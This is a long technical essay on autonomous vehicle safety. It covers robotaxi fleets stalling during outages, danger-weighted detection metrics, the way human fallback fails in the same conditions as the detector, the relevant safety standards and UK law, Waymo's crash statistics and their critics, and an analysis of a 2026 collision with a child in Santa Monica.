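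Lost communication is a more plausible cause in Wuhan than in San Francisco. Customer service told passengers about a network problem, and 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the cars stopped in place because they lost contact with the company's cloud platform. Officials have not confirmed this. 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026) reports that the service resumed in three districts in early August. A month later, Baidu had still not published the cause or the corrections it had made, according to 金融科技日报's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

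A company's first explanation for stopped cars can be wrong. In August 2023, about ten Cruise cars blocked two narrow streets in San Francisco for about 15 minutes. Cruise at first blamed a music festival several miles away for overloading the wireless network, according to Fortune (2023). Days later, it said that a pedestrian had deliberately obstructed the first car, which waited for a remote adviser while other Cruise cars queued behind it.

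Cruise still maintained that limited bandwidth had slowed its advisers' help to several cars, and that its field staff had to move some cars near the festival. KTVU's *Outside Lands not to blame* (2023) also reports that the company said its cars could pull aside and drive on without remote support. The jam is therefore poor evidence of what a network failure does by itself, but it shows how one waiting car can trap others.

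### When stopping is safe

Stopping is the right response when the car cannot determine whether the road ahead is clear. It does little harm at the kerb or in a parking space, and a stop of a few seconds is harmless at the stop line of a junction where the traffic lights are out, because every driver there has to pause. The danger increases with traffic speed and the length of the stop.

A car that stops in its lane on a fast road becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind it. A driver at 80 km/h who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 69 metres to stop, and a lorry in front can hide the stationary car until the driver is much closer to it. Driver assistance may not help, since the Ford in San Antonio hit a stationary car that its systems had failed to detect. In Wuhan, videos showed other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis, according to Wang in *Baidu robotaxi outage in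 Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*.

On a city street, a stopped car does harm mainly by blocking traffic. If a lane carries 600 vehicles an hour, a car that blocks it for five minutes holds up 50 of them. At seven metres per vehicle, the queue is 350 metres long and can reach back through earlier junctions, where it blocks cross traffic and leaves ambulances no way around.

Whether a stop is safe therefore depends on both where the car is and which of its systems still work. If perception and braking still work, a car on an elevated road should normally continue slowly to a shoulder or exit, and a car inside a junction should clear it before stopping. If perception has failed, even a short move could be dangerous, as the Cruise pullover in 2023 showed.

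This affects how Waymo's cars should be classified. Smith argues that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably Level 3, because it has not reached a minimal risk condition without help. SAE International's definition permits a stop in the lane, but Smith wants the standard to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition, so that a company could not treat every stationary car as a successful fallback.

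### Letting the car decide

The most direct way to prevent a backlog is to let the onboard software act when no answer comes. After the blackout, Waymo introduced a way to mark an area as having no power. A Waymo product director told the March hearing that cars in such an area no longer need to contact remote assistance at dark signals (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

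The change removes a human check from many crossings. The 7,000 crossings that day are some evidence that the cars can manage without it, but Waymo has not said how many involved a remote agent. The marking also has to reach the car over the network. A car could instead infer an outage from several dark signals in a row, even without a connection. In either case, it would have to obey any working signal.

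When a car gets no answer from remote assistance, its next action should depend on what it asked. At a dark signal, it can wait its turn and proceed slowly. If it asked whether a school bus has its stop signals on, it should stay where it is. Always proceeding after a set time would be dangerous, and always waiting would cause another jam like the one in San Francisco.

According to the commentary on Wuhan, the final draft of a Chinese national standard requires an automated driving system to handle unstable communication or failed remote assistance by itself. China issued the standard in August 2026, and it takes effect on 1 July 2027. It sets requirements for how a system triggers and carries out its minimum-risk response, according to Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety*.

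### Service limits and staged withdrawal

An operator can also limit the load before a queue forms by capping the number of cars in an area and sending no new trips into a blackout. In the model fleet, managers would have about five minutes to act before half the cars stopped. In San Francisco, Waymo suspended service 55 minutes after requests surged. It has since added automatic alerts for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, and a system that ranks operational problems by urgency.

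Cars remain on the streets after the service is suspended. Reports to the city peaked after 5:55 p.m., partly because each car returning to a depot had to cross more dark traffic signals and could send more requests. A staged withdrawal limits this by parking empty cars nearby, letting others finish their trips, and recalling cars in groups. Parking also takes planning, because 829 cars at six metres each need about 5 kilometres of kerb.

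The order in which agents release cars also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an agent who answers requests in order of arrival may release a car that is still blocked. Cars on ambulance routes and at the front of a queue should come first, which requires software that ranks requests across the whole fleet.

San Francisco has asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size, and joint exercises to test them. Waymo told the CPUC that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's current rulemaking, because the company had already identified improvements. The city has the better argument, because Waymo's changes mainly address dark signals, while an earthquake could also damage roads and cut the network. A useful exercise would remove the signals, the data connection and most of the remote staff at the same time,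 since a single event could cause all three losses and separate tests would not show their combined effect.

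## Assessing the safety of detection and human fallback together

A safety assessment has to estimate how often an automated vehicle will hurt someone, given its detector, the monitors that check the detector and the people who act as a fallback. Assessors cannot simply combine separate test scores for these parts, because the parts tend to fail in the same conditions.

### Why average precision is not a safety measure

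Average precision gives every pedestrian in a test the same weight. Suppose two detectors each find 95 of 100 pedestrians and raise equally few false alarms. Detector A misses five people on a pavement 70 metres away, while detector B misses five people standing in the vehicle's lane 15 metres ahead. Their scores can be identical, although a vehicle at 30 mph needs about 19.5 metres to stop and would hit the people detector B missed. Feifel and colleagues found that, in practice, the usual benchmark score mostly tracked performance on distant pedestrians.

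The score also doesn't measure how long a miss lasts. One detector with a 90% detection rate might miss each person at random in one image out of ten, and a tracker can easily fill those gaps. Another might detect the same nine out of ten people in every image and never detect the tenth. The chance of missing a randomly chosen person in ten consecutive images is one in ten billion for the first detector and one in ten for the second, but both get the same score when tested on single images.

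### Weighting each miss by its danger

The simplest correction is to count only misses within the vehicle's stopping distance. That distance changes with speed, so many researchers instead use time to collision, which is the distance to the object divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. A person standing 30 metres ahead is 2.2 seconds away at 30 mph and 1.0 second away at 65 mph.

A test can then give each pedestrian a weight w, such as 1 divided by the time to collision, and calculate

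weighted miss rate = Σ wᵢmᵢ / Σ wᵢ

where mᵢ is 1 for a missed pedestrian and 0 for a detected one. Suppose 90 pedestrians are 5 seconds away and 10 are 1.25 seconds away. A detector that misses five of the distant group has a weighted miss rate of 3.8%, and one that misses five of the near group has a rate of 15.4%. Without the weights, both rates are 5%.

Time to collision leaves out the grip of the road. The deceleration needed to stop in time takes it into account:

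a = v² / 2(d − vt)

where d is the distance, v the speed and t the reaction time. At 30 mph, with a reaction time of half a second, a person 60 metres away requires 1.7 m/s² and a person 30 metres away requires 3.9 m/s². Both are easy on a dry road. On the slippery surface that Feifel and colleagues assumed, which allows about 2.9 m/s², a vehicle that first detects the person at 30 metres will hit them.

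A weakness of these measures is that they depend on a prediction of where the person will go. A child standing on the kerb is not on a collision course, so the time to collision is infinite and an error in detecting the child has zero weight until the child steps out. A test that relied on the path predictions of Uber's software in Tempe would have rated the software's error as harmless for most of the car's approach to the pedestrian.

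Another approach runs the vehicle's planner twice, once with the correct objects and once with the detector's output, and measures how much the plan changes. One such measure, planning KL-divergence, compares the two sets of probabilities that the planner assigns to the vehicle's possible actions:

D = Σ p(action | true objects) × ln [p(action | true objects) / p(action | detected objects)]

Suppose the planner would brake with 90% probability if the detector reported a pedestrian in the lane, but with only 5% probability if the detector missed them. D is then about 2.4. Missing a person on a distant pavement might lower the probability of braking from 2% to 1%, which makes D only 0.004.

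The result depends on the planner. A planner that ignores pedestrians away from crosswalks would not change its plan when the detector misses one there, so the miss would score zero. Engineers can reduce this problem by also running the test with a separate, cautious planner. A count of people missed within the stopping distance is also worth reporting, since it doesn't depend on predictions.

### Adding up 100 hard encounters

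Even a good measure of the detector covers only part of the risk, because a collision also requires that the system fails to recognize the miss and that the human fallback fails. A hypothetical example has 100 hard encounters with pedestrians. Conditions are reasonable in 99 of them. In the other, perhaps at night in heavy rain, the detector, the system's recognition of misses and the human fallback all work badly. The example assumes that the system responds safely whenever it recognizes a miss.

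| | Each of the 99 encounters | The bad encounter |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the detector misses the person | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| Chance that the system does not notice the miss | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Chance that the human fallback then fails | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Chance of all three | 0.0001 | 0.072 |

The expected number of failures is 99 × 0.0001 + 0.072, or about 0.082. The bad encounter contributes 88% of it.

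An assessor who had only the average of each row (0.00199, 0.504 and 0.206) would underestimate the expected failures. Multiplying the three averages together and then by 100 encounters gives about 0.021 expected failures, a quarter of the true number. The result is too low because each chance is averaged over all encounters, while misses happen mostly in the one bad encounter.

The multiplication works if the assessor measures each chance in the conditions where the previous step failed:

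P(harm) = P(miss) × P(unnoticed | miss) × P(fallback fails | unnoticed miss)

Half of the detector's expected misses come from the bad encounter, which raises the chance that a miss goes unnoticed from 0.504 to 0.70. The fallback fails in 59% of unnoticed misses, so the human prevents 41% of the remaining failures, not the 79% suggested by averaging over all encounters. With these conditional rates, the product is now correct.

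In the same calculation, if better training halved the fallback's failure rate in the 99 ordinary encounters, expected failures would fall by only 6%, whereas halving it in the bad encounter would cut them by 44%. A safety assessment should therefore count human help only for what it achieves in the conditions that cause the misses. A takeover study in clear daylight provides almost no evidence about takeovers in heavy rain at night, and a remote agent's results on parked vans provide little evidence about how the agent would handle a school bus with traffic passing it.

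An error here also weakens the requirement for the detector. Suppose a company will tolerate one failure per million encounters. With the correct figures, 41% of misses lead to a failure, so the detector may miss at most 2.4 people per million encounters. With the averages, 10% of misses seem to lead to a failure, so the company would accept a detector that misses 9.6 per million.

### What the safety standards require

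Four standards shape how carmakers assess these risks. All cover process and evidence, and none sets a maximum miss rate for pedestrians.

ISO 26262 covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the injuries could be, how often the vehicle is in a situation where the fault could cause harm, and how easily the driver or other people can avoid that harm, which is called controllability. At C1, at least 99% of drivers can normally avoid harm. At C2 the share is at least 90%, and at C3 it is below 90%. When severity and exposure have the worst ratings, a C3 hazard requires ASIL D, the strictest development process, a C2 hazard requires ASIL C, and a C1 hazard requires ASIL B.

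A fallback that works four times in five falls within C3, so it gets no credit under this scheme. The evidence for better ratings can be weak. The standard's guidance accepts a test in which 20 drivers all succeed as support for C2, but that result shows only that at least about 85% of drivers would succeed (at 95% confidence). Showing 99% at the same confidence would take about 300 drivers with no failures. The drivers would also have to be as unprepared for the fault as they would be on the road.

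A detector that misses a pedestrian in fog may be working as its engineers built it, so ISO 26262 does not cover the miss well. ISO 21448, the standard on safety of the intended functionality, covers hazards that arise from inadequate design or performance even though nothing has broken. Developers look for triggering conditions, such as low sun or an unusual posture, and sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They then have to reduce the known hazardous scenarios and argue that few unknown ones remain. ISO 21448 also covers foreseeable misuse, so a carmaker that relies on a driver to supervise has to consider a driver who trusts the system too much and looks at a phone.

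UL 4600, first published in 2020, applies to vehicles that drive without human supervision and requires a safety case. Hodge and colleagues describe a safety case as documented evidence joined by a structured chain of arguments. Engineers start from a hazard to the whole vehicle, work out how each component could contribute to it, and derive requirements for that component. The limit of 2.4 misses per million encounters is a requirement of this kind. Testers who did not build the component should then verify it. UL 4600 also requires a company to identify the people on whom safety still depends, including remote staff and maintenance crews, and to argue that they will do what the safety case assumes.

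A safety case can become outdated, like a map. Hodge and colleagues therefore say a company has to maintain it for as long as the system is in use, and the system should log every violation of its requirements. UL 4600 uses measurements called safety performance indicators for this. One assumption in the example above is that the fallback fails in at most 80% of bad encounters. If road records show that it fails in 95% of them, the safety case no longer holds, even without a crash.

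ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) adapts the two ISO standards to machine learning. Under it, developers should specify what a trained component must achieve, show that the training and test data cover those requirements, and keep monitoring the component after release. It covers the driver or remote agent in less detail. Engineers account for that person's contribution earlier, when they decide how much of the risk the trained component must remove by itself.

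These standards give companies considerable freedom to choose targets and arguments. That suits a fast-changing technology, but an assessor could accept a neat argument based on the wrong averages. A reviewer should look first at the conditions in which the company measured how well its human fallback works.

### UN and UK rules on human fallback

At the start of 2026, a UN working party approved a draft regulation for automated driving systems that is broader than Regulation 157, the Level 3 rule described earlier. The draft relies on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring on the road. As under Regulation 157, a system that depends on a fallback user must stop the vehicle if that user fails to take over.

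Under the United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle counts as driving autonomously only if nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. A company therefore cannot meet this standard by relying on a driver to watch for what the detector misses.

The Act distinguishes vehicles that have a "user-in-charge" from those that do not. A user-in-charge sits in the vehicle and must take over after a transition demand, but is generally not liable for how the vehicle drives before that. The demand must give the person enough time to take over, and the vehicle must act safely if the person does not respond. A vehicle without a user-in-charge needs a licensed operator, which is responsible for overseeing its journeys and dealing with problems such as breakdowns. The government said in 2025 that it planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half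 of 2027.

The safety principles under the Act must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This is a higher standard than the average driver, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. It is also much harder to measure, because crash records combine all drivers.

### Waymo's pedestrian crash rate

Crash data from public roads avoid the problem of combining separate probabilities, since each crash reflects the whole system, including its remote staff. The largest dataset comes from Waymo, which publishes its driverless mileage and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The table covers crashes that involved a pedestrian and injured someone, regardless of fault.

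| Data up to | Driverless miles | Waymo's crashes | Expected from human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 220.6 million | 6 | 81 | −93% |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 7 | 93 | −93% |

Waymo marks both differences as statistically significant. Seven crashes are consistent with a long-run average of 2.8 to 14.4 over the same distance, according to the exact Poisson method that Waymo applies to its crash rates. If the human benchmark is correct, the reduction is therefore between about 84% and 97%.

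A peer-reviewed study by Waymo's researchers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), reached a similar conclusion with fewer miles. It covered 56.7 million miles up to January 2025 and found significantly fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. The largest total reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, at 96% (confidence interval 87% to 99%).

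The benchmark starts from police records of crashes and estimates of how far people drive in the same counties, excluding freeways. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most and corrects for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. That correction raises the benchmark by almost half. Without it, the expected number of pedestrian crashes would be about 63, and Waymo's seven would still be 89% fewer.

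A crash rate also depends on whether it counts crashes or crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A company counts every crash involving one of its vehicles, so Waymo compares its fleet's rate with the rate of crashed vehicles. Comparing any fleet's rate with the rate of crashes would make the fleet look worse than it is.

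The benchmark is a modeled estimate, and it changes. Between the March and June editions, the expected number of pedestrian crashes fell from 0.37 to 0.34 per million miles. The benchmark for all injury crashes in San Francisco also fell, from 7.25 to 6.71, so the change did not come only from a different mix of cities. Waymo's March figures would probably look slightly different if recalculated now. Errors of this size hardly matter here, because the benchmark would have to be about 13 times too high for the fleet to be no safer than human drivers, or more than six times too high at the upper end of the interval.

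### Independent checks and criticisms

The IIHS, the insurers' research body that tested reflective clothing, did its own comparison of crashes by Level 4 vehicles and by human drivers. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) took the Level 4 crashes from the reports that companies must send to NHTSA, and the human drivers' crashes from state records. They removed crashes with a safety operator on board and read the remaining reports to judge which ones a human driver would typically have reported to the police. This left 64 driverless crashes, according to Claims Journal's *Wyamos Are Way Safer Than Human Drivers, IIHS Finds* (2026).

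Over roughly 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). That is a 68% reduction, with an uncertainty range of about 60% to 76% from the small number of crashes alone. CBT News reports that injury crashes were 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. These figures combine all kinds of crashes, so they support Waymo's method more than its specific result for pedestrians.

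The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes two limits of the IIHS study. Waymo did not carry driverless passengers on freeways during the study period, and its cars often drive empty, so fewer people are on board to be hurt. Without freeway driving, the result covers only ordinary streets, where most pedestrians are. Empty cars matter little for pedestrian injuries, because pedestrians are outside the car.

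Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports that other critics say the comparison sets expensive new cars against an average fleet with many old ones, and so mostly shows the value of automatic emergency braking. The best evidence against this view comes from insurance claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a 25.3-million-mile study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than recent models with modern driver assistance. Newer equipment therefore explains little of the difference, at least when claims of all kinds are counted together.

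Koopman makes a different criticism in the same Infobae article, arguing that overall safety figures can serve as publicity that plays down unusual cases, traffic jams and minor incidents. The cars that blocked ambulances in San Francisco and drove into closed freeway lanes rarely hit anything, so they barely affect a crash rate. Reuters reported that school bus incidents continued after Waymo's remedy, but these don't appear in the figures unless someone is hurt. Waymo's comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car contributed to them. The human records omit such crashes too, but an automated car that brakes or stops oddly could cause them more often than a human driver does.

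Some critics ask why cities with robotaxis have not become safer. According to Streetsblog New York City's *Waymo Is Not In The 'Vision Zero' Toolbox* (2026), traffic injuries in San Francisco rose from 2,896 in 2023 to 2,907 in 2025. The article calls this an increase of 2.6%, but those counts differ by 0.4%. City totals are also a poor test of robotaxi safety, because if robotaxis drove 2% of a city's miles and had 90% fewer injury crashes, the total would fall by 1.8%, which is less than its chance variation.

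The article's concern about extra traffic is stronger. Waymo replies that total mileage would have to rise by more than 80% before its service caused a net increase in crashes. That threshold is misleading because the effect depends on what each trip replaces. A robotaxi trip that replaces a bus ride or a walk adds car traffic. By Waymo's figures, replacing an ordinary car mile with a robotaxi mile removes 82% of that mile's injury crashes, while an additional robotaxi mile adds 18% as many as an ordinary car mile would. Crashes would increase if there were more than about 4.6 additional miles, including empty ones, for every mile replaced.

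Nobody can make the same comparison for most other companies, because they don't publish their mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This can show which types make up a larger share of automated vehicles' crashes than of human drivers', but not whether automated vehicles are safer. For example, if human drivers have 100 crashes, 10 of them with pedestrians, and an automated fleet has 20 over the same distance, 2 of them with pedestrians, the pedestrian share is 10% for both, although the fleet's crash rate is 80% lower. IIHS president David Harkey says in the institute's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that current data collection is not good enough to monitor a large expansion. IIHS wants national reporting of both crashes and mileage.

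### The mileage needed for claims about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so estimating their rate takes far more miles of driving. If deaths occur at random at a rate λ per mile, the chance of seeing none in n miles is e^(−λn). Setting this to 5% gives λn = 3.0. After n miles without a death, the true rate is therefore probably below 3/n (at 95% confidence), a result known as the rule of three.

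*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US road death rate for 2022 as about 1.34 per 100 million miles. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive 3 / (1.34 × 10⁻⁸) miles, or 224 million, without a death. About 7,500 of the roughly 42,500 people killed on US roads that year were pedestrians, a rate of about 0.235 per 100 million miles. The table shows how the required distance grows if deaths occur.

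| Deaths seen | Upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed, all road deaths | Miles needed, pedestrian deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 224 million | 1.3 billion |
| 1 | 4.74 | 354 million | 2.0 billion |
| 2 | 6.30 | 470 million | 2.7 billion |

Waymo drove about 51 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, it would need about five more years to reach 1.3 billion miles, or less if its fleet grows, and it would have to get there without killing a pedestrian. The national rate is only a rough benchmark because it includes rural roads and freeways and counts people killed instead of vehicles involved.

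A safe fleet can easily fail this test by bad luck. A fleet with a true death rate one fifth of the human rate would still have a 45% chance of at least one death in its first 224 million miles. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough to detect a significant difference in deaths, and it doesn't report deaths separately. It reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths, about three where human drivers would have had 58. This is good evidence about severe harm in general, but it cannot rule out a rare type of failure that is unusually deadly.

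### New software, new cities and different routes

Waymo's 271 million miles cover many versions of its software. The company says that dividing the data by version would weaken the statistics, and that studies of older safety features also combined versions and even manufacturers. Combining versions is reasonable for judging the service's overall effect so far, but the result is less useful for judging the version on the road today.

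The fleet would take less than three weeks to drive 10 million miles. If a new version injured no pedestrians over that distance, then by the rule of three its pedestrian injury rate would probably be below 0.30 per million miles, just under the human benchmark of 0.34. Showing that it is no worse than Waymo's past record of 0.026 would take about 116 million miles without such an injury. Driving that far would take more than six months, and the company would have replaced the version by then.

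A bad release can also go unnoticed in the combined figures. If a faulty version made pedestrian injuries ten times as frequent for 5 million miles, the fleet would have about 1.3 of these crashes over that distance instead of 0.1, and Waymo's reported reduction would fall by about one percentage point. Companies therefore have to catch such faults with simulation, replayed drives and counts of less serious events, as Waymo did when its engineers noticed a rise in school bus incidents.

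Waymo's combined crash reduction also depends partly on where its cars drive, so expanding to new cities can change it. Its injury crashes were 90% below the benchmark in San Francisco but 65% below it in Los Angeles. None of its cities in the data has much snow, and driving more dry miles would not show how the cars perform in snow. A small increase in bad conditions can also have a large effect. If two of the 100 hard encounters in the earlier example happened in bad conditions instead of one, the expected failures would rise from 0.082 to 0.154.

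The choice of test routes can cause a similar problem before release. Suppose a car makes a serious error in 1% of scenes near schools and 0.1% of other scenes. Its overall error rate is 0.19% on routes where 10% of scenes are near schools, and 0.37% on routes where 30% are. A company that moved its tests from the first routes to the second would make the same software look nearly twice as bad, and moving them the other way would make it look better.

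*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction. One network turns each recorded scene into a short list of numbers, and a second predicts from them whether the scene came from the old or new tests. If the second network does no better than guessing, there is no detectable shift. On the paper's artificial data, it was right 49.9% of the time when the two sets matched, 53.1% when they differed in one region and 64.9% when they differed widely. For a moderate shift, the method finds the types of scene that have become more or less common and weights each type's old results by its new share of scenes divided by its old share, as in the earlier example of foggy training images.

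In the school example, scenes near schools get a weight of 3 and other scenes get 0.78. Applying these weights to the old results gives 0.37%, the correct rate for the new routes. The method cannot correct for scenes missing from the old tests. It also assumes that scenes with similar numbers are equally difficult. If the network does not distinguish children from adults, a route with more children will still look easier than it is. Large weights make the estimate noisier, so Lu and colleagues cap them. Their method makes no correction when the shift is very large.

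### A child hit in Santa Monica, January 2026

A crash rate compares a fleet with all drivers. After an individual crash, people more often ask what a careful driver would have done, a comparison closer to the UK's legal standard. A collision in Santa Monica, California, shows how much the answer depends on when the comparison begins.

At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January 2026, an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school, just after dropping off a passenger in front of it, according to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The girl got out of the last of five cars queuing at a stop sign in the opposite lane and hurried across the road between that car and the large SUV ahead of it. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and hit her with its front right as it braked. She reported minor injuries,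 so the crash is presumably one of the seven in Waymo's count.

Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) says the car detected the pedestrian as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. It also says that, according to the company's peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The statement does not show the calculation, but readers can roughly check it using the numbers given.

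The girl came from the car's left and had almost crossed in front of it. If she was in view for about 2.7 metres and ran at 3 m/s, the car had 0.9 seconds before impact. Braking from 17 to 6 mph at 7 m/s² takes 0.7 seconds, which leaves 0.2 seconds for detecting her and applying the brakes. A human who braked equally hard but started 0.3 seconds later than the car, half a second after she appeared, would have hit her at 14 mph. Few drivers react that quickly. UN Regulation 157 models a careful driver responding to a car that cuts in on a motorway, and allows 1.15 seconds before braking begins. With that delay, a driver travelling at 17 mph would have hit her without slowing. Waymo's claim about reaction is therefore plausible, and may even overestimate how quickly a human would react.

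But the claim assumes that the human would also have been driving at 17 mph. With equal reaction time and braking, the highest initial speed from which the car could have stopped before reaching her is roughly

√(17² − 6²) = 15.9 mph

The collision happened about 40 feet (12 metres) beyond the end of a school zone with a 15 mph limit. If the car had still been going 15 mph, it would probably have stopped just short of her. At 10 mph, even a human driver who took 0.8 seconds to start braking could have stopped. These estimates assume steady braking and that she was first seen at the same distance. A slower car would also have arrived a little later, when she might already have crossed.

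NHTSA's investigation, *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026), covers both how the car reacted and whether it approached with appropriate caution, given the school, the time of day and the young pedestrians nearby. It mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles. The NTSB describes those vehicles as a queue at the stop sign, but in either case they hid the space behind them while parents were dropping off children.

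In Waymo's favour, the car was driving 8 mph below the limit that applied at the point of impact, and many human drivers would have gone faster. Requiring cars to crawl past every line of stopped cars would also delay traffic across a city. But near a school at drop-off time the delay is small, since driving 100 metres at 10 mph instead of 17 takes about nine seconds longer. The software had reason to slow down before it detected the girl, because its view was blocked and someone could have been in the hidden space. A careful and competent driver would probably have been going more slowly, so the comparison at 17 mph does not establish that the car met that standard.

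The human fallback could not have helped in time. A remote agent in Michigan called the emergency services after the impact and later directed the car to the kerb. An assessment of this encounter should therefore not count remote assistance as a safeguard against the collision, though it may have reduced the harm afterwards. To find out how a careful driver would have approached, investigators could measure how fast people drive along the same street when parents are dropping off their children.
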